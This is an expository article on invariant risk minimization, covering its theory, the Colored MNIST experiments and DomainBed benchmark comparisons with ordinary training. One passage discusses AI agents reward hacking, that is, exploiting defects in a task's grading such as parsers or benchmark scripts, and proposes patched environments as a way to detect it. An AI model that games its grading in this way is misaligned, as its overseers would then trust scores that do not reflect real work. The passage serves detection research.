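# Theoretical and empirical failures of invariant risk minimization

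## What invariant risk minimization promised (2016–2019)

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a machine-learning model on data from several different conditions, so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) because models often do well on data that resemble their training data but badly elsewhere, having learned to use something that merely accompanied the right answer. From 2020 on, theorists proved that IRM can keep the wrong features, and benchmark studies found that it rarely beats ordinary training. Lopez-Paz, one of the method's four inventors, now largely agrees, writing in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM as a superior alternative "was limited".

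Invariant risk minimization is motivated by the more general question of whether comparing environments can separate what a model should rely on from what it should not. Here, an environment is one condition under which people collect data or run an AI agent, such as a camera's location, a hospital, or one version of a software task.

### Cows, camels and camera traps

The 2019 paper opens with a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs come from green pastures and most of the camel photographs from deserts, so the classifier can reach a low training error by labeling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. A classifier that does this fails on a cow standing on a beach.

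The training procedure did what it was designed to do. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the examples and picks the model with the lowest average error on them. Relying on grass lowers that average, as does relying on the animal's shape, and nothing in ERM favors one over the other. Including a few cows on beaches in the training set may not help. In Lopez-Paz's later version of the story, the model applies the color rule to most pictures and memorizes the labels of the exceptions, so it keeps the color rule even as training error falls to zero.

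The cows in the cow-and-camel example come from a real study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), though the camels are invented. Beery and colleagues ran photographs through ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. It labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. To measure the effect more systematically, they used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each image to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations.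 The visible background was therefore probably not the only cause. The mix of species probably does not explain the gap either, since it was similar overall in the two groups.

Arjovsky and colleagues propose that a training algorithm could learn not to rely on grass to identify cows by using information that practitioners usually discard, namely where each picture was taken. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pastures, and 90% of those from another. Cows and grass are strongly associated in both countries, but the strength of the association differs, which shows that it is an accident of where the pictures were taken. The standard practice of pooling and shuffling the pictures hides this difference. Grass in this example is an environmental feature, one whose relation to the label changes between environments, and people loosely call using such a feature relying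 on a spurious correlation. The shape of the cow is an invariant feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

In symbols, each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$, and the risk $R^e(f)$ is the expected error of a model $f$ in that environment. ERM minimizes the average of $R^e(f)$ over the training environments. The goal in the 2019 paper is more ambitious, to minimize the worst case over all environments, including those that nobody has sampled:

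$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}R^e(f).$$

No algorithm can compute this from training data alone. IRM assumes that whatever stays constant across the training environments also stays constant across the rest. This works only if the training environments differ in the right respects. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states that the method's success depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments while useful ones stay constant. If exactly 80% of the cow photos from each country had been taken on grass, grass would have looked invariant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

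### Invariant causal prediction

The bet has a statistical pedigree. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2016, used invariance to find the causes of a quantity. Their starting point is a known property of causal models. If one conditions on all the direct causes of a target $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ does not change when somebody interferes with other variables in the system. In the linear version, there is a set $S^*$ of predictors and one vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$, nonzero only on $S^*$, such that in every environment

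$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the predictors in $S^*$ and has the same distribution everywhere.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, goes through every subset $S$ of the variables and tests, at a significance level $\alpha$, whether a regression of $Y$ on $S$ is the same in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and outputs the variables common to all the subsets that pass. In one of their examples, from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of one gene varied more after interventions elsewhere in the genome than without them, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once they conditioned on the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, and the second gene survived as a candidate cause.

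The test accepts the true set $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, the intersection of all accepted sets is contained in $S^*$. The output therefore contains no false causes with at least that probability, though it may miss true ones. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so the method returns no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that are identifiable in principle. In the linear Gaussian case, separate interventions on every variable other than $Y$ are enough to identify all of them.

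Searching over subsets of variables does not carry over to photographs. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so even a 28-by-28 image has $2^{784}$ subsets of pixels. Peters and colleagues suggest screening the variables first or capping the number of causes, which helps when only a few of dozens or hundreds of candidates are true causes. But no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow, because the relevant variables are shapes and textures that some function must first extract from the pixels. A search over subsets of pixels cannot find that function.

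The restriction to linear relations was less fundamental. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) replaced the comparison of regressions with a test of whether $Y$ is conditionally independent of the environment given the variables in $S$. Of the versions they tried, one that fits a single nonlinear model to the pooled data and then compares its errors between environments was quite robust. However, the causes were still hard to detect when there were more than two, and the method still needed a list of named variables to search.

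### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate their own method with a problem small enough to solve by hand. Three quantities arise in order:

$$X_1\leftarrow\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$ from both. There are two training environments, one with noise variance $\sigma^2=10$ and one with $\sigma^2=20$. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

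| Predictors used | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

The last row comes from the general formulas $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ for $X_2$. $X_1$ is a guess at $Y$ with error variance $\sigma^2$, $X_2$ is a guess with error variance 1, and the best combination weights each by its reliability. The weights therefore change with $\sigma^2$, and only the regression on the cause alone keeps the same coefficient.

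Using $X_2$ greatly reduces training error in this example. Pooling the two environments gives the ERM rule $\frac{1}{16}X_1+\frac{15}{16}X_2$, which has mean squared errors of 0.92 and 0.96 in the two environments, while the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20. But in a new environment with $\sigma^2=0.1$, the ERM rule has an error of 0.88 and the causal rule 0.1. If someone intervenes and sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM rule predicts a value near 937,500 whatever $Y$ is, while the causal rule is unaffected. Over all the environments that the 2019 paper allows, which include arbitrary interventions on $X_2$, $\hat Y=X_1$ is the only rule whose worst-case error is finite.

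Several existing methods fail to find this rule. Robust optimization, which minimizes the error in the worst training environment, is equivalent to ERM with different weights on the environments, and every such weighting here gives a predictor that relies mostly on $X_2$. A common form of domain adaptation looks for features with the same distribution in every environment, so it would discard $X_1$, whose variance doubles from one environment to the other. Invariant causal prediction requires the noise in $Y$ to have the same distribution in every environment. It does not in this example, so with enough data the test rejects even the correct set $\{X_1\}$.

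### The objective

IRM splits the model into two parts. A featurizer $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the name "classifier" stays even when the task is regression). The principle is to find a featurizer on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R^e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{w'}R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ in every training environment }e.$$

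Here $w'$ ranges over all classifiers on the same features, so the constraint requires that none of them beat $w$ in any training environment. For the usual losses, this means that whenever the featurizer produces the same value $h$ in two environments, the average label given $h$ must be the same in both. A cow-like shape, for example, must be labeled "cow" equally often in both countries. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and no limit on the form of $w$, the constraint becomes the conditional independence that Heinze-Deml and colleagues test, which holds when the environment carries no further information about the label given the features. IRM thus keeps the criterion of invariant causal prediction but replaces the search over subsets of named variables with a learned featurizer, which may be a neural network applied to raw pixels.

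The constraint and the error minimization are both necessary. In the worked example, a featurizer that ignores its input satisfies the constraint, because the best constant prediction is zero in each environment. Minimizing the error rules this featurizer out, since a model that discards an invariant feature predicts worse than it could. The solution should then be the optimal invariant predictor, the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and nothing else. In the example, this is $\hat Y=X_1$.

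### From the principle to a trainable loss

The constrained problem has two levels. Checking a single candidate featurizer means solving another optimization problem for each environment, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. They minimize

$$\sum_{e}\big[R^e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy.

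The squared distance between $w$ and $w^e_\Phi$, the best classifier in environment $e$, is the obvious choice for $D$ but works badly, as the worked example shows. Let the featurizer output $(X_1,\,cX_2)$, where $c$ controls the scale of $X_2$, and fix the classifier at $(1,0)$, which reads only the first feature. The right answer is $c=0$. For any other $c$, the best classifier is $(\alpha_1,\,\alpha_2/c)$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the joint regression coefficients from the table, because the classifier can undo the scaling of $X_2$. The squared distance is then $(1-\alpha_1)^2+\alpha_2^2/c^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The distance is zero only at $c=0$. Gradient descent on this penalty therefore moves away from the solution.

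The remedy is to avoid solving for the best classifier. In least squares, $w$ is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, so one can measure by how much it violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\big\rVert^2.$$

In the same example, this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, or $100c^2$ in the first environment and $400c^2$ in the second. It is a smooth, convex function of $c$ with its minimum at $c=0$.

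The penalty still has a loophole, because multiplying all the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing the classifier by $\gamma$ shrinks the penalty toward zero without changing the predictions. The split between featurizer and classifier is arbitrary, since any invertible transformation can move from one into the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes the loophole by fixing the classifier in advance and training only the featurizer. If the fixed classifier is $(1,0,\dots,0)$, only the first feature affects the predictions, so the featurizer can output a single number and the classifier becomes multiplication by 1.

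It looks odd that a constant could monitor anything. For linear models a theorem in the paper justifies it. A vector of coefficients $v$ is an invariant predictor, for some choice of linear featurizer, if and only if $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$ in every environment. The left-hand side is the rate at which the error changes when one scales all the predictions up or down together. The condition therefore says that no environment would gain from a slight rescaling. IRM with the classifier restricted to multiplication by a single number is known as scalar IRM, and its penalized form is the algorithm that people actually run, IRMv1:

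$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the dummy multiplier $w$ at $w = 1$. In this form, the penalty applies to any convex loss and takes only a few extra lines of code to implement.

In the example, this formula gives the ERM rule a gradient of about $+0.59$ in the first environment and $-0.59$ in the second, because its predictions are slightly too large in the first and slightly too small in the second. For $\hat Y=X_1$ the gradient is zero in both. Among all linear rules $aX_1+bX_2$, only the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero have zero penalty across the two environments. The causal rule has the lower error of the two, so a large enough $\lambda$ leads to the right answer. But $\lambda$ must exceed about 41 before the causal rule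 scores better than the ERM rule, because the causal rule's training errors are so much higher.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" discusses weaknesses in its own method. The penalized problem is not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts. Restricting the classifier may also admit predictors that are not invariant, and the paper leaves open whether the error term always excludes them. In 2021, other researchers showed that IRM and IRMv1 can have different solutions.

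### What the 2019 theorem guarantees

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to other environments. The paper proves that it does for linear models under certain conditions. It assumes that the label depends on hidden invariant features $Z_1$ through $Y^e=Z_1^e\cdot\gamma+\varepsilon^e$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The model's input is $X^e=S(Z_1^e,Z_2^e)$, a linear scrambling of $Z_1$ with other features $Z_2$ that may correlate with both $Z_1$ and the noise. Some linear map must be able to recover $Z_1$ from this input.

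Let $d$ be the dimension of the input and $r$ the rank of the linear featurizer, meaning the number of independent directions it keeps. The theorem states that about

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments are enough, if they are sufficiently different from one another. A predictor that is invariant across those environments is then invariant across all of them.

The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose the learned coefficients differ from the correct ones by a nonzero vector $\delta$. Each environment then yields an error vector $q_e=\mathbb{E}[X^eX^{e\top}]\,\delta-\mathbb{E}[X^e\varepsilon^e]$, and optimality in that environment requires the featurizer to map $q_e$ to zero. A featurizer of rank $r$ can map only $d-r$ independent directions to zero. If the environments are diverse enough for the vectors $q_e$ to span more than $d-r$ dimensions, this is impossible, so the learned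 coefficients must be correct. The required diversity, called linear general position, holds for almost every choice of covariance matrices.

This result is more general than invariant causal prediction because it does not require Gaussian data or a causal graph among the observed variables, and it allows the useful features to be mixed into the input. However, it requires many environments. With 100 input dimensions, the formula gives 199 environments for a featurizer of rank 1, 100 for rank 10 and 52 for rank 50. "Invariant Risk Minimization" calls the result pessimistic. In the paper's two-variable example, the formula gives about three environments, but two are sufficient.

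There is no theorem for nonlinear featurizers. The authors hoped that each environment would again remove one degree of freedom, so that enough diverse environments would leave only the invariant solution. They reported that they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it holds almost everywhere, and they left this to future work. The main attraction of IRM over invariant causal prediction was that it could handle images with neural networks, and in 2019 the evidence for IRM in that setting was experimental.

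### The first experiments

"Invariant Risk Minimization" reported two experiments. The first enlarged the worked example to ten causes and ten effects, drew 1,000 samples from each of three environments, and tested eight variations, some of which added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction, which is cautious by design, rejected most of the variables, including true causes. All of this data was linear, so the experiment provides little evidence about how IRM performs on images.

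The second experiment, Colored MNIST, became the standard test of the method. MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. In Colored MNIST, each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The label is then flipped at random in 25% of cases, so a classifier that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. Each image is colored red or green according to its final label, but the color is reversed with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit does in training, with 80% and 90% accuracy, but the same color rule is right only 10% of the time in the test environment.

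| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on images without color | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied on color, as the dataset was designed to encourage. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that color can give on average, and since no rule that combines color and digit can beat 85% on this data, the excess must come from memorizing individual images. IRM's training accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher, even though the color statistics of its two training environments differ by only ten percentage points. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a model that never sees color. A nonlinear network had apparently learned from the data alone which feature to ignore.

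Still, the experiment favors the method. The authors added its single environmental feature by hand and varied the feature's strength between the training environments, as the method requires. The result also took some tuning. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a programmer's notes on rebuilding the method, includes a request for any hyperparameters that make the training stable. The notes also record that the authors' code leaves the penalty off at first and then raises it abruptly. Other researchers later questioned how the authors had made such choices.

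### Exploits as environmental features

The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue in which two students wonder where else invariance might apply. One suggests treating episodes of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, as environments. A related use is to catch agents that rely on exploits, which are behaviors that get a high score through a defect in the task or its grading instead of by doing what the designers wanted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that is supposed to minimize visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets. For agents that work on computers, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes the typical opening as a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script that the agent comes across during its work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*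 (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which models instructed to look for exploits found them in 22% of the tasks. A patched environment is a copy of a task with a suspected defect removed. (*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead adds known loopholes around an intact task.) According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a sound report on such behavior should state whether it persists once the loophole is closed. This resembles the cow example fairly closely. In the original environment, an exploit goes with a high score as grass goes with cows, and the score alone does not distinguish it from competent work. In the patched environment, the exploit should no longer raise the score, while honest work should score about the same as before.

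## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training (2020–2026)

Experiments on Colored MNIST showed that IRM can ignore a feature added for that purpose. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), by two of IRM's inventors, was the first large test on more ordinary images. It compared fourteen algorithms, including IRM and ERM, on seven datasets. On average, IRM did slightly worse than ERM. Later comparisons on naturally collected data have also found no reliable gain from IRM.

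These benchmarks test domain generalization, which means training on several environments (called "domains" in this literature) to perform well on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed about a hundred articles on the topic from the previous decade. The articles used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so it was hard to tell whether a reported gain came from the algorithm or from more careful tuning.

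### How DomainBed works

DomainBed is a software testbed that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. Each dataset has between three and six environments. DomainBed hides one, trains on the rest, measures accuracy on the hidden one, and repeats this for every environment. For each algorithm and hidden environment, it tries 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. For IRM, these include the penalty weight λ, which ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the length of the warm-up before the penalty takes full effect. The researchers ran the entire study three times with new random choices, training 58,000 models in total.

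Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST. The other five contain photographs, drawings and other pictures, and range in size from 9,991 images to 586,575 in DomainNet. One of them, Terra Incognita, consists of camera-trap pictures from four of the locations that Beery and colleagues studied. On these five datasets, all the algorithms start from ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection.

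Somebody must then pick one of the 20 trained models. This step, model selection, is routine in ordinary machine learning, where one holds back some data that resemble the test data and keeps the model that does best on them. In domain generalization no such data exist, since the test environment is by definition unseen. DomainBed therefore reports results under three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
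- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains extra copies of each model, each without one of the training environments, and scores every copy on the environment it did not see. The settings with the best average score win, and DomainBed retrains with them on all the training environments.
- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on held-back data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to benchmark, because a real user has no such data. It gives a rough idea of what an algorithm could do if someone knew the right settings. To limit the advantage, they allow one look per combination of settings, at the end of training.

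"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (2020) argues that choosing a model selection rule is part of the learning problem, because each rule assumes something about how the test data relate to the training data. It describes algorithms without a selection rule as incomplete, and the 2019 paper on IRM did not provide one.

### The results

The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the hidden environments of each dataset, with ERM first and IRM second.

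| Dataset | What differs between environments | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How color relates to the label | 51.5 / 52.0 | 36.7 / 40.3 | 57.8 / 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0 / 97.7 | 97.7 / 97.0 | 97.8 / 97.5 |
| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 77.5 / 78.5 | 77.2 / 76.3 | 77.6 / 76.9 |
| PACS | Art, cartoon, photograph or sketch | 85.5 / 83.5 | 83.0 / 81.5 | 86.7 / 84.5 |
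| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product or real picture | 66.5 / 64.3 | 65.7 / 64.3 | 66.4 / 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the camera trap | 46.1 / 47.6 | 41.4 / 41.2 | 53.0 / 50.5 |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 40.9 / 33.9 | 40.6 / 33.5 | 41.3 / 28.0 |
| Average | | 66.6 / 65.4 | 63.2 / 62.0 | 68.7 / 66.9 |

IRM's average is lower than ERM's under all three rules, by 1.2, 1.2 and 1.8 points. Under training-domain validation, it ranks twelfth of the fourteen algorithms. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, has the highest average under that rule, at 67.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule. CORAL is an exception in their own figures, leading ERM by 65.0 to 63.2 under leave-one-domain-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

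IRM made little difference on most of the datasets but did serious harm on DomainNet, the largest, which accounts for most of its average deficit. Without DomainNet, IRM would trail ERM by only about 0.2 points under the first two selection rules and lead by about 0.1 under oracle selection. Its DomainNet results also vary far more between repetitions than ERM's, with standard errors of 2.8 to 5.1 points against 0.1 to 0.2. Oddly, IRM does worse on DomainNet under oracle selection than under training-domain validation. One likely reason is that oracle selection uses only the final state of each model, while training-domain validation can use an earlier one, from before the penalty has done much damage.

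IRM made no clear difference on Terra Incognita, the closest of the seven datasets to the problem that motivated the method. Under training-domain validation, IRM scored 47.6% and ERM 46.1%, with standard errors of 0.8 and 1.8 respectively. IRM did better at two of the four camera locations and worse at the other two. Under oracle selection, it scored 2.5 points lower than ERM.

ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented it well. On the four datasets where they compare it with the best published results, their ERM averaged 81.9% accuracy, while the best competitor on each dataset averaged 81.6%. Some of those competitors used a smaller network, ResNet-18. Moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised ERM's own accuracy by 3.7 points, three times the gap between ERM and IRM, so much of the field's apparent progress could have come from better networks.

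The study's hyperparameter search also used 20 trials, which is fairly few for a method as sensitive to its settings as IRM. As a check, the authors ran 100 trials on PACS, and accuracy under training-domain validation hardly changed. But the figures they report from this check are for ERM, which has no λ to tune.

### Colored MNIST without the answer key

IRM's only large win in the table is on Colored MNIST, where it scores 67.7% against 57.8% for ordinary training. This win depends on oracle selection, and the lead shrinks to half a point under training-domain validation. The results for the three environments show why. Each environment is named here by how often color agrees with the label, which is 10% of the time in the reversed environment.

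| Selection rule | Algorithm | Hidden: 90% agreement | Hidden: 80% agreement | Hidden: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 |
| | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| Leave one domain out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 |
| | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 |
| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |

Only the last column, where the reversed environment is held out of training, repeats the 2019 experiment. Using color improves accuracy in both of its training environments, and under training-domain validation all fourteen algorithms score between 9.8% and 10.5%, as a model that used only color would. In the other two columns, the reversed environment is in the training data and roughly cancels the color signal from the other training environment, so ERM learns to recognize the digit on its own.

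Training-domain validation selects the settings with the highest accuracy on data held out from the training environments. In the two training environments, color predicts the label about ten percentage points better than the digit does, so a model that uses color scores higher on the held-out data than one that ignores it. Validation therefore favors settings under which IRM's penalty fails to make the model ignore color.

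Leave-one-domain-out validation fails in a different way because, with two training environments, each copy of the model trains on only one, so IRM has nothing to compare. A related problem probably explains the odd scores near 50% in the first two columns. In those columns, the relation between color and label is reversed between the two training environments, so a copy that learns the color rule in one performs very poorly in the other. The best average validation score therefore goes to settings under which the model learns almost nothing.

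With oracle selection, IRM was 58.5% accurate in the reversed environment, roughly twice ERM's 28.7%. The 20 settings therefore included good ones for IRM, but neither of the rules available to a real user selected them.

The success reported for IRM in 2019 also relied on using test data to choose hyperparameters. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report that Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM networks with random hyperparameters and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, but chose the hyperparameters for ERM arbitrarily. The 66.9% for IRM in the original table is therefore an oracle result, while the ERM baseline is untuned.

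For a fairer comparison, Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks with each method, drawing hyperparameters at random from the original ranges, and compared the full range of results. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on the original Colored MNIST problem, so tuning alone did not explain its advantage. But the network they selected using only the training environments had a notably higher test error than a model that always outputs zero. They knew of no principled way to choose the penalty weight λ.

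The oracle average is not very stable either. In the first version of the DomainBed study (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, July 2020), which covered nine algorithms and 45,900 networks, IRM narrowly beat ordinary training under oracle selection, 69.2% to 68.9%. It scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and 36.0% on DomainNet, both higher than in the final version. Under the two selection rules that a real user could apply, IRM was already about a point behind.

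### Other comparisons

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, uses naturally occurring distribution shifts and includes some text tasks. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training on WILDS.

The same paper describes a more informative test by Dranker and colleagues (2021) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when they used the genres of a standard dataset as environments, but it did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Genres differ in many ways, but not necessarily in the strength of the shortcut that a model has learned. This also matters for detecting exploits, because anyone who builds a patched environment starts from a suspected defect and deliberately varies it.

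ERM has become harder to beat. Teterwak and colleagues (2025) found that ERM++, a more thoroughly tuned version of ERM, outperformed both the earlier ERM baselines and all the recent specialized methods on DomainBed, as quoted in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

In May 2026, Dong, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods, using training-domain validation. IRM was not among them, so the study bears on it only indirectly. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method reached 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it fits less well for diagnosing motor faults, where the best method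 reached 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. No method was best throughout, so the results don't show which one to prefer for a new problem. One method that did well at recognizing actions in kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below ERM.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that a claim such as "IRM does not outperform ERM" is impossible to prove in general because it leaves the experimental setting open. They showed that it holds for their datasets, networks and search ranges, and left readers to judge how much that setting matters. They also doubted whether some of the tasks were sensible, pointing out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few.

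They note in the 2020 version of their paper that, in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct for a given image. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". This supports a more specific objection, that IRM has little to gain and may lose accuracy if the training environments contain no strong environmental feature, or if that feature's relation to the label does not reverse in the test environment.

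Zhu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They compare the best possible classifier that sees only the input, $f_{\text{pool}}$, with the best possible classifier that also receives some information $M$ about the environment, $f_{\text{DI}}$. Let $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{DI}}$ be their error rates, averaged over environments drawn at random. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}(X)\neq f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\}\big]\ \le\ R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ \Pr\big(f_{\text{pool}}(X)\neq f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\big),$$

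where the margin $\gamma$ is the difference in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up. Knowing the environment helps only to the extent that it changes the best answer, and it helps most where that answer is fairly certain. In the standard image benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues argue, one classifier is close to optimal in every environment. The gap is then near zero, and ERM is hard to beat.

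In the same framework, $R_{\text{pool}}$ is by definition the lowest average error that any rule based on the input alone can reach. IRM produces such a rule, so given enough data from enough environments, it cannot beat ERM on a typical new environment. It can outperform ERM only when there are few training environments or when the test environment is unlike them, as in the reversed version of Colored MNIST. Benchmark tables mostly report averages, although IRM's stated goal was always to improve worst-case performance.

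A related observation, called "accuracy on the line", is that in many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from elsewhere, and the relation is nearly linear. Where this holds, models do well in new environments by doing well in familiar ones, so a method that gives up training accuracy for invariance starts at a disadvantage. DomainBed's results with larger networks fit this pattern, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet largely determines performance in new environments.

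Pretraining also makes it doubtful that the test environments are unseen. A ResNet-50 trained on the art, cartoons and sketches in PACS and tested on its photographs has already been pretrained on photographs from ImageNet. ERM scored 97.2% on the photographs and between 79% and 85% on the other three styles. These scores are consistent with contamination but are only weak evidence of it, because photographs may simply be easier to classify. Prior exposure would benefit both ERM and IRM, and would leave both with a smaller gap between training and test environments to close. The problem is presumably worse for models trained on large parts of the internet.

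These objections explain why DomainBed could have missed a real benefit. To test for one, researchers have to deliberately reverse a spurious correlation, as two 2026 studies do for text.

### Two tests with reversed correlations

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, extended DomainBed to texts from two sources, such as clinical notes from two sites. They sampled the training data so that about 80% of the texts from one source and 20% from the other had positive labels, then reversed the proportions in the test data. A model that guessed the label from the source alone would be right about 80% of the time in training and 20% in testing. Scores on data like the training data did not predict scores after the reversal.

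Tan and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst-performing group of texts and averaged it over three datasets. ERM reached 0.57 and IRM 0.59, a difference well within the variation between runs. Downsampling, which discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources and then trains as usual, reached 0.65. It requires only the source of each training text, which IRM also requires.

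This counts against the idea that IRM's benefits would appear as soon as a benchmark reversed a correlation. But the design is a poor fit for IRM, because changing the proportion of positive notes between sites also changes how legitimate clues relate to the label. Suppose a telling phrase occurs in 60% of positive notes and 20% of negative ones at both sites. A note with the phrase is positive 92% of the time at the site where 80% of notes are positive, but only 43% of the time at the site where 20% are. The phrase means the same thing at both sites, yet IRM's criterion classifies it as an environmental feature. Tan and colleagues derive a different condition for robustness in their setting, which is that predictions should not depend on the source once the label is known.

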